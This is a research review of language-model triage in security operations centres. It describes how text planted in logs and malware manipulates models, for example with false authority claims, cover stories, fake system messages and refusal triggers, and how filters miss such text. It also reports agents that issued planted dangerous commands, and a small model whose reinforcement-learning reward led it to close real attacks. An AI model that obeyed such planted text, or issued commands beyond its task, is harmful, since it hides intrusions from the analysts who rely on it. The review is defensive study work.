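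Restricting a model's output to a fixed set of labels can stop it from repeating a malicious link or writing a persuasive false explanation. But text planted in the logs can still influence which label the model chooses, and "benign" has to be one of the options, or the system could never close an alert.

It is less clear why false claims of authority worked more than twice as often with restricted output as with marked fields alone. Pandey and Bhujang argue that a choice between two labels made the model defer more to the false claim, but elsewhere they describe the system as having three labels. They also say the restriction is applied after the model answers. If so, some of the extra benign labels could come from how the software converted answers into labels. Comparing the answers before and after conversion would show whether they did.

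### How a summary can hide an attack

Without defences, text that imitated the log's structure or an earlier verdict made 96% of summaries misleading. In these summaries, the model left out the attack, described it mildly or concluded that no action was necessary. The researchers counted none that explicitly labelled the attack benign. A summary has to leave out most details, so an omission doesn't look like an error to an analyst who hasn't read the log.

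A monitor that searched the summaries for the word "benign" would therefore miss nearly all of these attacks. Checking whether each summary mentions the behaviour that set off the alert would be better. Ordinary software can do this, because the detection rule records what it matched.

The count of zero explicit labels may be slightly too low. In the paper's example of a successful attack, the summary describes the traffic as routine and includes the phrase "has been classified as benign". The summary is misleading however it is scored, but that phrase should have counted as an explicit label, so the scoring probably missed some wordings.

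Hidden instructions corrupted recommendations less often than summaries, but the error is more direct because the analyst is advised to do nothing about a real attack. In Microsoft's trial, analysts missed many more malicious emails when the agent had marked them safe, so an analyst would not reliably catch a wrong recommendation.

### A simulator that did worse than guessing zero

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst, a program that predicts the outcome of each attack from earlier published results. They compared its predictions with GPT-4o mini's behaviour in all 48 conditions. The program needs no language model, so other researchers can repeat a test for free and get identical answers.

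| Task | Correlation with the real model | Average error of the simulator | Average error of always predicting 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summary | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommendation | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The last column is calculated from the published success rates. Always predicting that the attack fails would have been more accurate than the simulator on labels and recommendations, and about as accurate on summaries.

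The simulator was most wrong about direct commands, predicting that they would suppress 92% of malicious labels without defences when in fact they suppressed none. Earlier studies had found such commands effective against older models. A SOC that relied on the simulator would have focused on an attack that already failed against its model. For the most effective attack on undefended summaries, the simulator predicted a rate of 95% and the real rate was 96%, but it underestimated how well that attack worked against the defences.

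A simulator can be wrong about which attacks matter, even when its designers base it on published evidence, though one poor simulator doesn't show that all simulators are poor. Simulators are still useful for checking that test software works and for suggesting what to test on a real model. Results from real models go out of date, and Pandey and Bhujang recommend repeating their tests whenever the model or prompt changes.

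### What the experiment did not measure

The success rates are for single log entries, but an intrusion usually leaves several. If false authority had an independent 68% chance of hiding each of ten entries, it would have a 2% chance of hiding all ten. The real chance is probably higher, because a model that accepts a claim once is likely to accept it again in a similar entry.

The attacker also had no chance to learn from failure, whereas real attackers can try different wordings and see whether the SOC blocks them. SC Media's sponsored article *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites research in which human testers got past all 12 defences they tried. The table's rates for defended systems are therefore better treated as minimums for a persistent attacker.

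The benign entries contained no planted text, so the experiment could not measure forced escalation, in which an attacker makes harmless activity look dangerous. Forced escalation could make decoys much more effective. In the earlier example, triage escalated 20% of 5,000 decoys, and analysts read between six and seven of the attack alerts. If planted text raised the share of decoys escalated to 68%, analysts would read only two or three.

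The paper also doesn't report how often each defence led the model to call benign entries malicious, so some of the protection may have come with extra reviews.

The synthetic entries may not match what a model would see in a real SIEM, which may shorten, reformat or drop fields and could remove planted text in the process. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* tests which attacker-written fields survive in a production SIEM and influence the agents that read from it.

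### Newer models and agents that can act

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models, including two released in 2026, as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. The agents could issue commands, which Shah's software intercepted. Shah planted 32 attacks in realistic logs and ran each one five times per model. Ten other logs contained no attack.

| Model | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued one when nothing was planted |
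|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 99% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 88% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 63% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33% | 41% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 16% | 58% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12% | 43% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 0% |

The two Claude models were the most resistant, but Sonnet's results show that recognising planted text isn't enough to prevent dangerous actions. Sonnet noticed the attack in 72% of runs and never issued the planted command, yet it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of runs, compared with none when the logs were clean. A triage agent could similarly reject a planted verdict and still give too much weight to the false story around it.

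Disguise also made these attacks more effective. In five attempts at each, GPT-4o always resisted an obvious override but always followed an instruction that cited an invented company procedure. Commercial filters had the same weakness. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text when Shah removed the surrounding log format. These filters mainly scan for direct commands, which models already resist best.

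Telling the agents to report their findings without fixing anything reduced the attack's success rate to below 2% for every model except Llama, which still issued the planted command 30% of the time. This is a good precaution for agents that repair systems, but it does little for triage, where the report alone can lead a SOC to wrongly close an alert.

The amount of surrounding data also affects whether planted text works. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes 2,250 tests of a log summariser that used five small open models. The planted text was meant to get an attacker's email address into the summary as a contact for the incident. It succeeded in 16% of all runs. When one log entry contained the text, it succeeded in 60% of runs with ten entries and in none with 50.

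Some attacks failed because the summariser's initial search for relevant entries never retrieved the planted one. This happened in two of the nine conditions, so a low success rate may mean only that the model never received the planted text. Triage is closer to the ten-entry case, because a good investigation narrows the data to a few relevant records.

A filter may work better if it accounts for how log data is organised. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which planted data led agents to compromise the systems they managed. Cleaning the data according to its structure blocked those attacks without reducing normal performance. It is unclear whether this method would stop an attacker who knew how the cleaning worked.

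Pandey and Bhujang propose requiring the model to cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Software could then reject any verdict that depends on a field an outsider can write. It would reject a verdict based on a false approval in a user agent, but accept one based on a matching entry in the SOC's own list of approved activity.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Instructions hidden in logs have worked against a commercial product. In *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), the security company Tenable describes planting text in logs through the user agent. When a customer asked Google's assistant about the logs, the text could make the assistant display a phishing link. In response, Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That removes the easiest way to exploit the flaw, but it wouldn't stop planted text from making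 a summary omit an attack.

Tenet ran a related test on working systems by sending false reports to Sentry, a service that collects software errors. AI coding assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's harmless test code, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). No public report seems to document criminals using logs to mislead a SOC's triage system, but such an attack could easily go unnoticed because it is meant to stop people from looking.

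Log text addressed to a language model isn't always meant to mislead it. In *How many states are there in the United States?*, Stevens (2026) found many copies of the title question in the logs of decoy servers. The senders were looking for unprotected language models they could use for free. A filter that escalated every prompt in a log would also send these to analysts.

Criminals and state-backed groups plant text in malware to influence AI analysis. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, identified 84 such samples from four malware families. One sample falsely claimed to be a harmless program for generating prime numbers, and at least four other attackers copied the claim word for word. In Fetterman's tests, the most effective techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of runs. Fetterman also points out that the text has to be readable to work, so defenders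 can search for it and treat it as a sign of malice.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP used prompt injection against security scanners based on language models. This case is closer to triage, because a scanner also flags what deserves attention.

Other attackers try to prevent an AI from reaching any verdict. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware, linked to North Korea with high confidence, that contains 38 false system messages about problems such as full disks and expired sessions. The messages are apparently meant to make an AI agent abandon its analysis. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that a Russia-aligned group added a request for help with a nuclear weapon to a malicious script, hoping that a model would refuse to read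 further.

Planted text can stop capable models. The Indian Express' *What is context bombing* describes a test in which the security company Tracebit used it as a defense against attackers, placing text that triggers refusals in a simulated cloud account. Claude Opus 4.8 gained full control of the account in 93% of runs without the text, but failed every time it encountered the text. The same kind of refusal could stop a triage agent partway through an investigation.

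If the SOC's system closes an alert that has no verdict, the attacker has hidden the attack without persuading the model of anything. ESET, which found the Russian script, advises treating a missing answer as a reason for further checks, according to ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026). That is the safer default, but an attacker could then put the same text in thousands of harmless requests, which would all go to analysts.

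## A simulated pipeline in which fixed rules limit what the model may close

Planted text does less harm if the model it misleads cannot close the alert. Canale tested this idea in November 2026 on a simulated company. Fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and a language model could close only the others. In the first three runs, the model hid none of the attacks that the detectors had found, but in three later runs it hid four.

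### A company with 26 kinds of attack

The simulation imitates a large computing provider, based on Google's published descriptions of its systems. It has 200 employees and 166 servers, and 35 log sources record about 415,000 events a day. Canale added 26 types of attack, such as an employee using emergency access when there is no emergency, or a service copying a whole database table. He also added legitimate work that looks similar, such as nightly backups and engineers responding to real outages.

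Sixteen of the attack types existed when he tuned the detection rules. He wrote the other ten afterwards, to test the pipeline on attacks that nobody had prepared for.

### Combining weak signals

Many of these attacks leave only faint traces in several logs. A login from a new laptop is rarely worth an alert, and neither is using production tools at night, but the two together on one account may be. The pipeline therefore keeps a risk score *r*, between 0 and 1, for each person, machine and service. When a signal with weight *w* arrives, it updates the score with a formula called a noisy-OR:

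new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*).

If each signal had an independent probability *w* of coming from an attack, this would be the chance that at least one of them did. The weight is the detector's own score *s*, reduced according to *f*, the number of times the rule fires in a day:

*w* = *s*/(1 + *f*/10).

Suppose the new-laptop rule has a score of 0.8 and fires four times a day, so its weight is 0.8/1.4, or 0.57. The night-time rule has a score of 0.6 and fires twice a day, so its weight is 0.50. (These scores and rates are invented.) The pipeline raises an alert at a risk of 0.7, so neither rule is enough alone. If both fire together for the same person, the risk is 1 − 0.43 × 0.50, or 0.79, which is enough to raise an alert.

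Risk halves every six hours. If the night-time signal came six hours after the new laptop, the earlier risk would have fallen to 0.29 and the total would reach only 0.64. An attacker could exploit this by working slowly. A longer half-life would make that harder but would also produce more false positives, which rose from about 10 to 120 a day when Canale increased the half-life from one hour to 24.

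Discounting frequent rules cut false positives from 290 to 30 a day with no loss of recall, but it can also make the pipeline miss attacks. If the new-laptop rule fired 90 times a day, its weight would drop to 0.08 and the two signals together would no longer raise an alert. In one experiment, employees installed 300 harmless new programs a day, and recall on attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. The experiment represents ordinary business change, but an attacker who could set off a rule repeatedly might get the same result on purpose, depending on how quickly the pipeline updates its counts.

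The formula also treats signals as independent when they often are not. For example, an engineer who travels with a new laptop can trigger both rules innocently. Canale therefore uses the scores to rank alerts and warns against reading them as probabilities.

Finally, the pipeline passes 40% of a signal's weight to linked accounts and machines, for instance from a laptop to its owner. With false positives limited to ten a day, this raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that left traces in more than one layer of the company's systems. It raised recall by only three percentage points on attacks confined to one layer.

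### Why the budget is ten false positives a day

The study's main score is R@10, the share of attacks found before false positives exceed ten a day. Canale chose a small fixed limit because analysts' attention is the scarce resource. Running the detectors costs less than $0.0003 per million events.

Simple signatures narrowly beat the best fusion method on recall alone, but within the budget they find no attacks, while fusion finds 71%. Rules with the kind of exceptions that a SOC normally maintains find 52%, so fusion's advantage over a well-run SOC is closer to 19 percentage points than 71.

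### Using the model as a filter

Canale first let a language model triage every alert that fusion produced. The model received the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it, and background such as the employee's role and usual hours. If the model labeled the alert benign with at least 70% confidence, the pipeline closed it. A stricter version required 90% confidence and a risk score below 0.9.

The table covers one two-day run with 73 attacks, of which fusion had detected 39. Some counts are calculated from the published rates. An attack is lost if triage closes all its alerts.

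| Triage | False positives left, of 49 | Attacks lost, of 39 | Recall over all 73 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 0 | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4 | 17 (44%) | 30% |
| Flash-Lite, stricter rule | 11 | 11 (28%) | 38% |
| Gemini 4 | 5 | 12 (31%) | 37% |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 14 | 9 (23%) | 41% |

Both models removed about 90% of the 49 false positives, but this figure slightly overstates their performance. Eight of the 49 came from attacks that began during the run's 12-hour learning period, which the study does not score. Flash-Lite closed 45 of the 49, so at least four of those closures concerned real attacks.

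Gemini 4 saved analysts from reviewing 44 false alarms but closed 12 real attacks, a poor tradeoff of fewer than four saved reviews per lost attack. The simulation has about 49 attacks a day for 200 people, far more than a real company. If attacks were a hundred times rarer, the model would save around 370 reviews per lost attack, still far below the 10,000 needed to break even in the earlier cost example. The stricter rule had a much better tradeoff. It recovered six attacks that Flash-Lite had closed and added seven false alarms.

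Both models cited only events that were in the alert, and on real attacks more than half of the cited events belonged to the attack. This suggests that they often had the right evidence but misjudged it. Removing the background information lowered Flash-Lite's recall from 30% to 21%.

The Gemini 4 model was Hydrogen. Google designed it for speed, according to *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen AI model* (Kumari, 2026). Google intends two other versions, Carbon and Argon, for complex reasoning, and they might lose fewer attacks. The gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 could also be due to chance, since there were only 39 attacks.

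### Cover stories in fields the attacker writes

Fixed phrases that ordered the model to call an alert benign almost never worked, as Pandey and Bhujang also found. Canale then used another language model as the attacker. This model wrote text into fields that a real intruder would control, such as the name of the intruder's own program or the reason given for emergency access. It saw the triage verdict after each attempt and could try again.

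The successful texts gave an ordinary business reason for the activity, often claiming that somebody had approved it, and contained no instructions. Telling the model to treat every field as data gives little protection against this, because a false explanation can still affect the model's decision when it is treated as data.

| | Flash-Lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks tested | 46 | 28 |
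| Closed with no planted text | 19 | 4 |
| Also closed after one attempt | 6 | 4 |
| Also closed after all attempts | 15 (eight attempts) | 4 (four attempts) |
| Also closed under the stricter rule | 8 | 2 |

Cover stories raised Flash-Lite's losses from 41% of the tested attacks to 74%, and Gemini 4's from 14% to 29%.

Some of Flash-Lite's extra losses may be due to chance. In the test with fixed phrases, about 10% of verdicts flipped anyway. If every retry had an independent 10% chance of flipping a verdict, at least one of eight retries would succeed 57% of the time, almost exactly Flash-Lite's rate. Retrying with neutral text would show how much the stories contributed. An attacker would benefit either way, but only if they could keep retrying.

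The simulated attacker saw every verdict, while a real intruder would have to guess each one from how the SOC reacted. The models called the activity malicious after more than 80% of the attacker's attempts. A SOC that tracked repeated, changing explanations from one account could treat them as a sign of attack.

### Reinforcement learning made a small model close more

A company that cannot send its logs to an outside provider might train its own model. Canale trained Qwen3-4B, a small model that anyone can download, starting with supervised training on labelled alerts. For the main test, the training data excluded the ten attack types he had written later.

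He then continued training with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model answers each alert eight times, a program scores the answers against the known truth, and training makes the answers that scored above the average of the eight more likely. All six GRPO runs started from the model trained for one supervised pass through the data.

| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed, of 170 | Unseen-type attack alerts closed, of 83 | False positives closed, of 159 |
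|---|---|---|---|
| One supervised pass | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Two supervised passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then GRPO (three runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the supervised model | 17% | 71% | 95% |
| The same, with five times the penalty for closing an attack (two runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

Every GRPO run wrongly closed more attacks than the model it started from, and the increase was largest on unseen attack types. A second supervised pass reduced the number of attacks closed without adding false positives. That comparison is based on one training run, and a SOC would need separate data to decide when to stop training.

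Of the 83 alerts of unseen types, 56 concerned one kind of attack, emergency access without an emergency. The supervised model closed 25 of those 56, and GRPO raised this to as many as 55. The range of 43% to 86% therefore mostly reflects this one attack and is weak evidence about new attacks in general.

GRPO sometimes made results worse, but when the training data included every attack type, it lowered the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%. Canale ran that version only once.

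### What the reward paid for

The program scored each verdict as follows. It also adjusted the score according to whether the model cited genuine evidence.

| Model's verdict | Alert is an attack | Alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, so the alert closes | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If an alert has a probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and sending it for review earns 0.5*p*. Closing is therefore better when *p* is below 0.4. Above 0.5, "malicious" earns more than "needs review", so asking for a review is the best answer only when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5.

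A threshold of 0.4 means that a missed attack is only 2.5 times as bad as a review, by the earlier rule that an alert deserves review when *p* > *c*/*L*. The penalty for closing an attack would have to be almost 10,000 instead of 1 to produce the threshold of 0.0001 in the earlier example.

Canale hypothesizes that the model learned this incentive through GRPO and that performance suffered most on unseen attacks because the model gave them the lowest probabilities. He could not check the probabilities because every trained model stated 90% confidence in every answer, a figure it had copied from its training examples.

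The incentive does not fully explain the result. A supervised model that had learned accurate probabilities and always gave the more likely label would close an alert whenever *p* was below 0.5. A reward with a threshold of 0.4 should make that model close slightly fewer alerts. The incentive can explain the result only if the supervised model was already more cautious than the 0.4 threshold.

With the penalty for closing an attack raised to 5, closures of unseen types fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. The higher penalty should have helped in both runs, because it lowers the threshold to about 15%. Part of the reason it did not is that GRPO measures how far each answer's score is from its group's average in standard deviations. If a group of answers to an attack contains seven requests for review and one closure, the closure's score is about 2.5 standard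 deviations below average whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains at least three different scores.

Another possible cause is the mix of alerts the model learned from. In each run, all eight answers earned the same score in at least 281 of the 320 groups, so the model learned nothing from those groups. If most of the remaining groups concerned harmless alerts that the model had sometimes called malicious, training would have pushed it towards closing alerts regardless of the threshold. Counting the attack alerts in the remaining groups would test this.

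Other systems avoid assigning a numerical penalty to a missed attack. Chen and colleagues reject any instructions that miss a known threat, however many reviews the instructions would save. Ghifiardi instead limits the share of harmless alerts that triage may escalate, though a system that closed everything would meet that limit. ALERTPRO, a 2024 system that Wei and colleagues describe, uses reinforcement learning only to rank alerts, so it does not reward the model for closing them.

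### Fixed rules before the model

The final pipeline works in this order:

1. If a severe signal comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, it goes straight to analysts.
2. The pipeline combines the other signals, using tuned rules and the links between accounts and machines.
3. If the resulting alert has a risk of 0.9 or more, it goes to analysts without a model call.
4. The model judges the remaining alerts and can close one only with at least 90% confidence that it is benign.

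The detectors found 127 of the 209 attacks across three two-day runs. Of these, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, while whether the other 25 did depended on it.

| Model at the end | Recall | False positives a day | Attacks erased, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 17.8 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 | 61% | 5.8 | 0 |
| Flash-Lite | 60% | 11.1 | 1 |
| Small model, one supervised pass | 54% | 2.2 | 15 |
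| Small model, one pass and GRPO | 59% | 7.5 | 4 |
| Small model, two supervised passes | 61% | 10.2 | 0 |

The GRPO model in this table had trained on every attack type, which may be why it did better than the one-pass model. The small models' confidence was always 90%, so the confidence requirement never stopped them, and only the limits on which alerts they could judge offered any protection.

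### How much the rules and the model contributed

Gemini 4 wrongly closed 109 of the 395 alerts (28%) that contained evidence of an attack. It still missed no attack, because the links between accounts and machines produce several alerts for each attack, and at least one always stayed open.

This protection gives analysts more alerts to read. The pipeline sends them about 124 a day, of which only 5.8 are false positives. At 15 minutes per alert, that is 31 hours of work a day for a company of 200 people. A real company would have far fewer attacks and therefore far fewer of these alerts, but duplicates would still take up analysts' time whenever an attack occurred. Grouping the alerts into incidents would help, but the study does not include this step.

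Canale's own comparison suggests that the policy deciding what the model may close contributed less to the pipeline's success than he claims. With the same detectors and no fixed rules, Gemini 4 would have dismissed four of the 127 detected attacks. The rules prevented those four dismissals but added about 2.5 false positives a day. Applying the risk limit before the model call instead of after it avoided 19% of the calls without changing any decisions.

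Better detection made a much larger difference. On one run, recall was 37% with Gemini 4 placed after the simpler fusion method and 67% with it placed after the final detectors, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

The model's own contribution was modest too. The final detectors' R@10 matched their full recall in all three runs, so a SOC could have dropped the model, stopped reading at a suitable score and still found 61% of the attacks within ten false positives a day. Choosing that score in advance is harder. When Canale fixed thresholds beforehand in a separate set of runs, the same detectors averaged 11 false positives a day. Compared with that average, Gemini 4 saves about five false alarms a day, or a little over an hour of work, for about $1 in model calls. That is worthwhile if the model erases no attacks, but a single lost attack could cancel out years of savings.

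### Testing the claim that the model erases nothing

If the model erased each attack independently with probability *q*, it would erase none of *n* attacks with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound on *q*, which is about 11% for 25 attacks. The attacks probably weren't independent, because some were of the same type and the same model judged them all, so the true uncertainty is larger.

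Canale generated three more runs after fixing the design, and they confirmed that the rate was not zero. The pipeline found 57% of the attacks at 5.8 false positives a day. This time Gemini 4 erased four of the 128 attacks that the detectors had found. The study does not report how many of the 128 depended on the model. If a fifth did again, the model erased four of about 25, or 16%. Without a model, the same detectors would also have found 57% of the attacks within ten false positives a day.

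The test against an adaptive attacker was even smaller. Only eight of the original 25 attacks had alerts containing a field that an intruder could write. The attacker wrote cover stories for seven of these attacks, with four rounds of feedback, and erased none of the seven. The upper bound on the attacker's success rate is therefore about 35%.

Two details weaken the result. When the researcher scored the eighth attack again, Gemini 4 closed that attack's only alert without any planted text, because the model does not always give the same answer to the same input. The original result of zero out of 25 therefore depended partly on luck. In two of the other seven cases, the cover story got the targeted alert closed, and the attack stayed visible only because of another alert that the attacker could not write to.

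An attacker who understood the design would look for an attack that raised only one alert, with a risk below 0.9, and that a cover story could plausibly explain. The test did not allow this, because the attacker could change the text but not the attack. The attacker also couldn't flood a rule with harmless activity to lower the rule's weight, which might bring the real attack's risk below 0.9 or prevent an alert altogether.

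The fixed rules have the opposite weakness against decoys, because any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more goes to analysts and the model cannot remove it. An attacker who learned to produce such alerts could fill the queue. The study does not test a flood of decoys. A SOC could limit the damage by grouping similar high-risk alerts, but it would then have to ensure that analysts didn't miss a real attack grouped with the decoys.

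### New attack types and real logs

In the first three runs, the pipeline found 88% of attacks of the 16 types that existed when Canale tuned the rules, but only 14 of the 81 attacks (17%) of the other ten types. In the fresh runs, the figures were 84% and 19%. The detectors raised no alert for the 67 missed attacks, so the model played no part in missing them. A SOC that counted only the attacks its model erased would have recorded no failures.

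Some of these misses are easy to fix once someone knows about them. Three of the new types copy large amounts of data and leave traces in a single log. Checks for unusual volumes at each hour of the day found 29 of 39 such attacks in another set of runs, with no extra false positives. But those checks were written after the pipeline's misses were known, so they don't show how the pipeline would handle another new type of attack.

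The overall recall of 61% also depends on the share of attacks that were new types, which was 39% in those runs. Recall would be higher at a company that mostly faced familiar attacks, and could be much lower at one whose attackers deliberately avoided its rules.

The detectors performed poorly on real logs. Canale ran them on 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which include attacks by a team of authorised testers. Even when allowed 100 false positives a day, the detectors found the testers' activity only once, in an alert that covered 19 of 169 attack cases. They did so only after Canale added a neural network that the final pipeline does not use. On system records from a US defence research exercise, the detectors found all three labelled attacks but raised 109 false positives a day. When limited to ten a day, they found none of the attacks.

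These tests were harder than the simulation because the Los Alamos data have one log source and no list of who owns which machine, so the pipeline had little to combine. The simulated company records everything and knows the owner of every device, which few real companies could match. The approach could still work with good data from several systems, but these results provide no evidence that it does.

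The study's only author was testing an architecture he had proposed in an earlier essay. He wrote the attacks, the rules and the simulation, so his assumptions about what attacks look like could easily have shaped all three. However, he reports many results that count against his design, and he has published the code and result files for others to check. The language model judged only simulated alerts, so its error rate on real ones is unknown.

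## How governance methods for triage systems are tested

Governance methods limit what an automated system may decide. Canale's fixed rules are one example, and three papers propose others. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) limits how often a system mislabels an attack. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) places a checkpoint between an AI model and the logs it searches. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) requires specific evidence before an AI agent may act.

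| Method | What it limits | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical bound | wrong automatic labels on attack alerts | three public datasets, with six language models |
| Query broker | searches that a model proposes | no results yet |
| Evidence gate | actions that an agent proposes | 60,000 synthetic cases, and 150 cases that people labelled |

A system can satisfy any of these limits by passing all its work to people, so a good test also measures how much the system still does by itself and whether people can handle the rest. None of the three papers tested its method in a working SOC.

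### A bound on wrong labels

Li's system labels each attack alert with the technique behind it, taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The label can trigger an automatic response, and the wrong response wastes time or leaves the attacker in place. When the system's confidence is low, it abstains and passes the alert to an analyst.

A procedure called conformal calibration decides how sure is sure enough:

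1. Collect *n* past attack alerts whose techniques are known.
2. Have the model give each technique a probability. The alert's score is one minus the probability of the correct technique, so a high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new alert, list every technique whose score would be at or below the threshold. If the list has exactly one entry, apply that label automatically. Otherwise, send the alert to an analyst.

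Suppose there are 19 past alerts and the SOC tolerates a 10% error rate. The threshold is the 18th lowest score, because 0.9 × 20 = 18. If that score is 0.70, the list includes every technique to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30. Three invented alerts show the possible results.

| Alert | Flooding a service | Guessing passwords | Exploiting an application | Scanning | Result |
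|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | labelled as flooding |
| B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 | two candidates, so an analyst decides |
| C | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | no candidates, so an analyst decides |

The bound assumes that past and future alerts are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. If they are, the new alert's score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 past scores. The correct technique drops off the list only if the new score comes 19th or 20th, which has probability 2/20, or 10%. The system can apply a wrong label only when the correct technique is off the list, so the probability of a wrong automatic label is at most 10%.

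This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model tends to get a looser threshold, which puts more techniques on each list and sends more alerts to analysts.

### A system can meet the bound and still be useless

Li tested 18 combinations of model and dataset at four error targets, 72 configurations in all, and randomly split the data into calibration and test alerts five times. Wrong labels stayed within the target in all five splits for 65 configurations and exceeded it in at least one split for the other seven. This is consistent with the bound, which holds on average over possible splits. At the 5% target, the systems labelled an average of 83.4% of attack alerts correctly and 1.5% wrongly, and left about 15% to analysts.

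The bound limits wrong labels as a share of all attack alerts, so a system that labels few alerts can stay within it even if most of its labels are wrong. On traffic from internet-connected devices, Google's Gemma 2 9B automatically labelled only 9.9% of the alerts. It labelled 3.6% of the alerts wrongly, which is within the 5% target, but this means more than a third of its automatic labels were wrong.

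To fix this, Li also requires a minimum action rate. If a system acts on at least 80% of alerts and wrongly labels at most 5% of all alerts, then at most 5/80 of its labels, or 6.25%, are wrong. With a minimum action rate of 50%, 16 of the 18 combinations qualified.

Accepting more errors does not necessarily save analysts' time. When Li raised the error target from 5% to 20%, average correct labelling fell from 83.4% to 74.5%. A higher target keeps more techniques off the candidate list, so more alerts have no candidates and go to an analyst.

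Simpler methods did nearly as well as Li's. Without any abstention, 12 of the 18 combinations met the 5% target, compared with 16 under Li's method. In one detailed comparison, an ordinary confidence threshold matched the conformal threshold at a 1% target. At 5%, Li reports that the ordinary threshold labelled 100% of alerts correctly and 3.3% wrongly, which is impossible. The share labelled correctly must be 96.7%, slightly better than the 95.9% for conformal calibration. The conformal method's advantage is that it comes with a guarantee.

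A system can also look more accurate by using broader labels. If it confuses two kinds of password guessing but labels both "password guessing", the mistake isn't counted. Li shows that each of the model's mistakes becomes a wrong automatic label, a case for an analyst, or an error hidden inside a broad label. In a test on 47,425 real attack alerts, the hidden errors amounted to about one alert. But a SOC that used only the label "malicious" would never record a mistake on these alerts, because they all came from attacks.

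### Why the bound does not cover missed attacks

Li's system never decides whether an alert is benign, and its scores leave out the model's probability that it is. Suppose a model gives an alert a 98% chance of being benign, a 1.8% chance of being an exploit and a 0.2% chance of being something else. Once the system removes the benign share, the exploit's probability becomes 0.018/0.02, or 90%, and the system could automatically label the alert an exploit.

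Another system must therefore first classify each alert as an attack or not. If that system closes half of all attack alerts, Li's bound can still hold for the other half.

A SOC could apply the same procedure to closures. It would collect known attack alerts, look up each one's triage score, and set a threshold that at most a share α of future attack alerts should score below. This is hard to apply because it requires many known attack alerts, at least 99 for a 1% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the position in step 3 lies beyond the end of the list, and the only safe threshold is one that escalates everything.

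Alerts from the same intrusion also provide much less evidence than the same number of alerts from separate intrusions. Nearly all of NCSA's alerts from successful attacks seem to belong to the Postgres intrusion, so a threshold based on them would mostly reflect one attacker's web logins. The next intruder's alerts would not be exchangeable with them.

### Rare attacks make an overall error rate nearly worthless

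Setting one threshold from all alerts, benign and malicious, is easier because benign alerts are plentiful. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Chengze Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the problems with this approach. (Zhenpeng Li wrote the paper on attack labels.) It covers lung-cancer patients instead of security alerts, but the decision is similar. The system releases a patient without human review, flags the patient as urgent or passes the case to a doctor.

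Let π be the share of cases that are real, and suppose the system's list of possible answers leaves out the correct one in at most a share α of all cases. In the worst case, every such error falls on a real case. The guaranteed share of real cases that the system does not release is then only

1 − α/π,

or zero if α is larger than π. About 23% of the patients had the outcome that the model was meant to predict, so a 10% overall error rate guaranteed that the system would hold back just 56% of them. The table applies the formula to the earlier security examples.

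| Share of cases that are real | Guarantee at 10% overall error | At 1% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22.8% (lung-cancer patients) | 56% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2% (the example day of triage) | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| 0.01% (NCSA) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The audit focused on a change in how common the outcome was, using patients from a group in which it was rarer than in the model's original data. Li and colleagues corrected for this by shifting every score by the same amount in log odds until the average score matched the outcome rate in a small labelled sample. The correction reduced the number of patients doctors had to review by releasing more of them, including some who went on to have the outcome. Setting separate thresholds for patients with and without the outcome reduced these releases, but it sent nearly everyone to review because the sample contained too few patients with the outcome.

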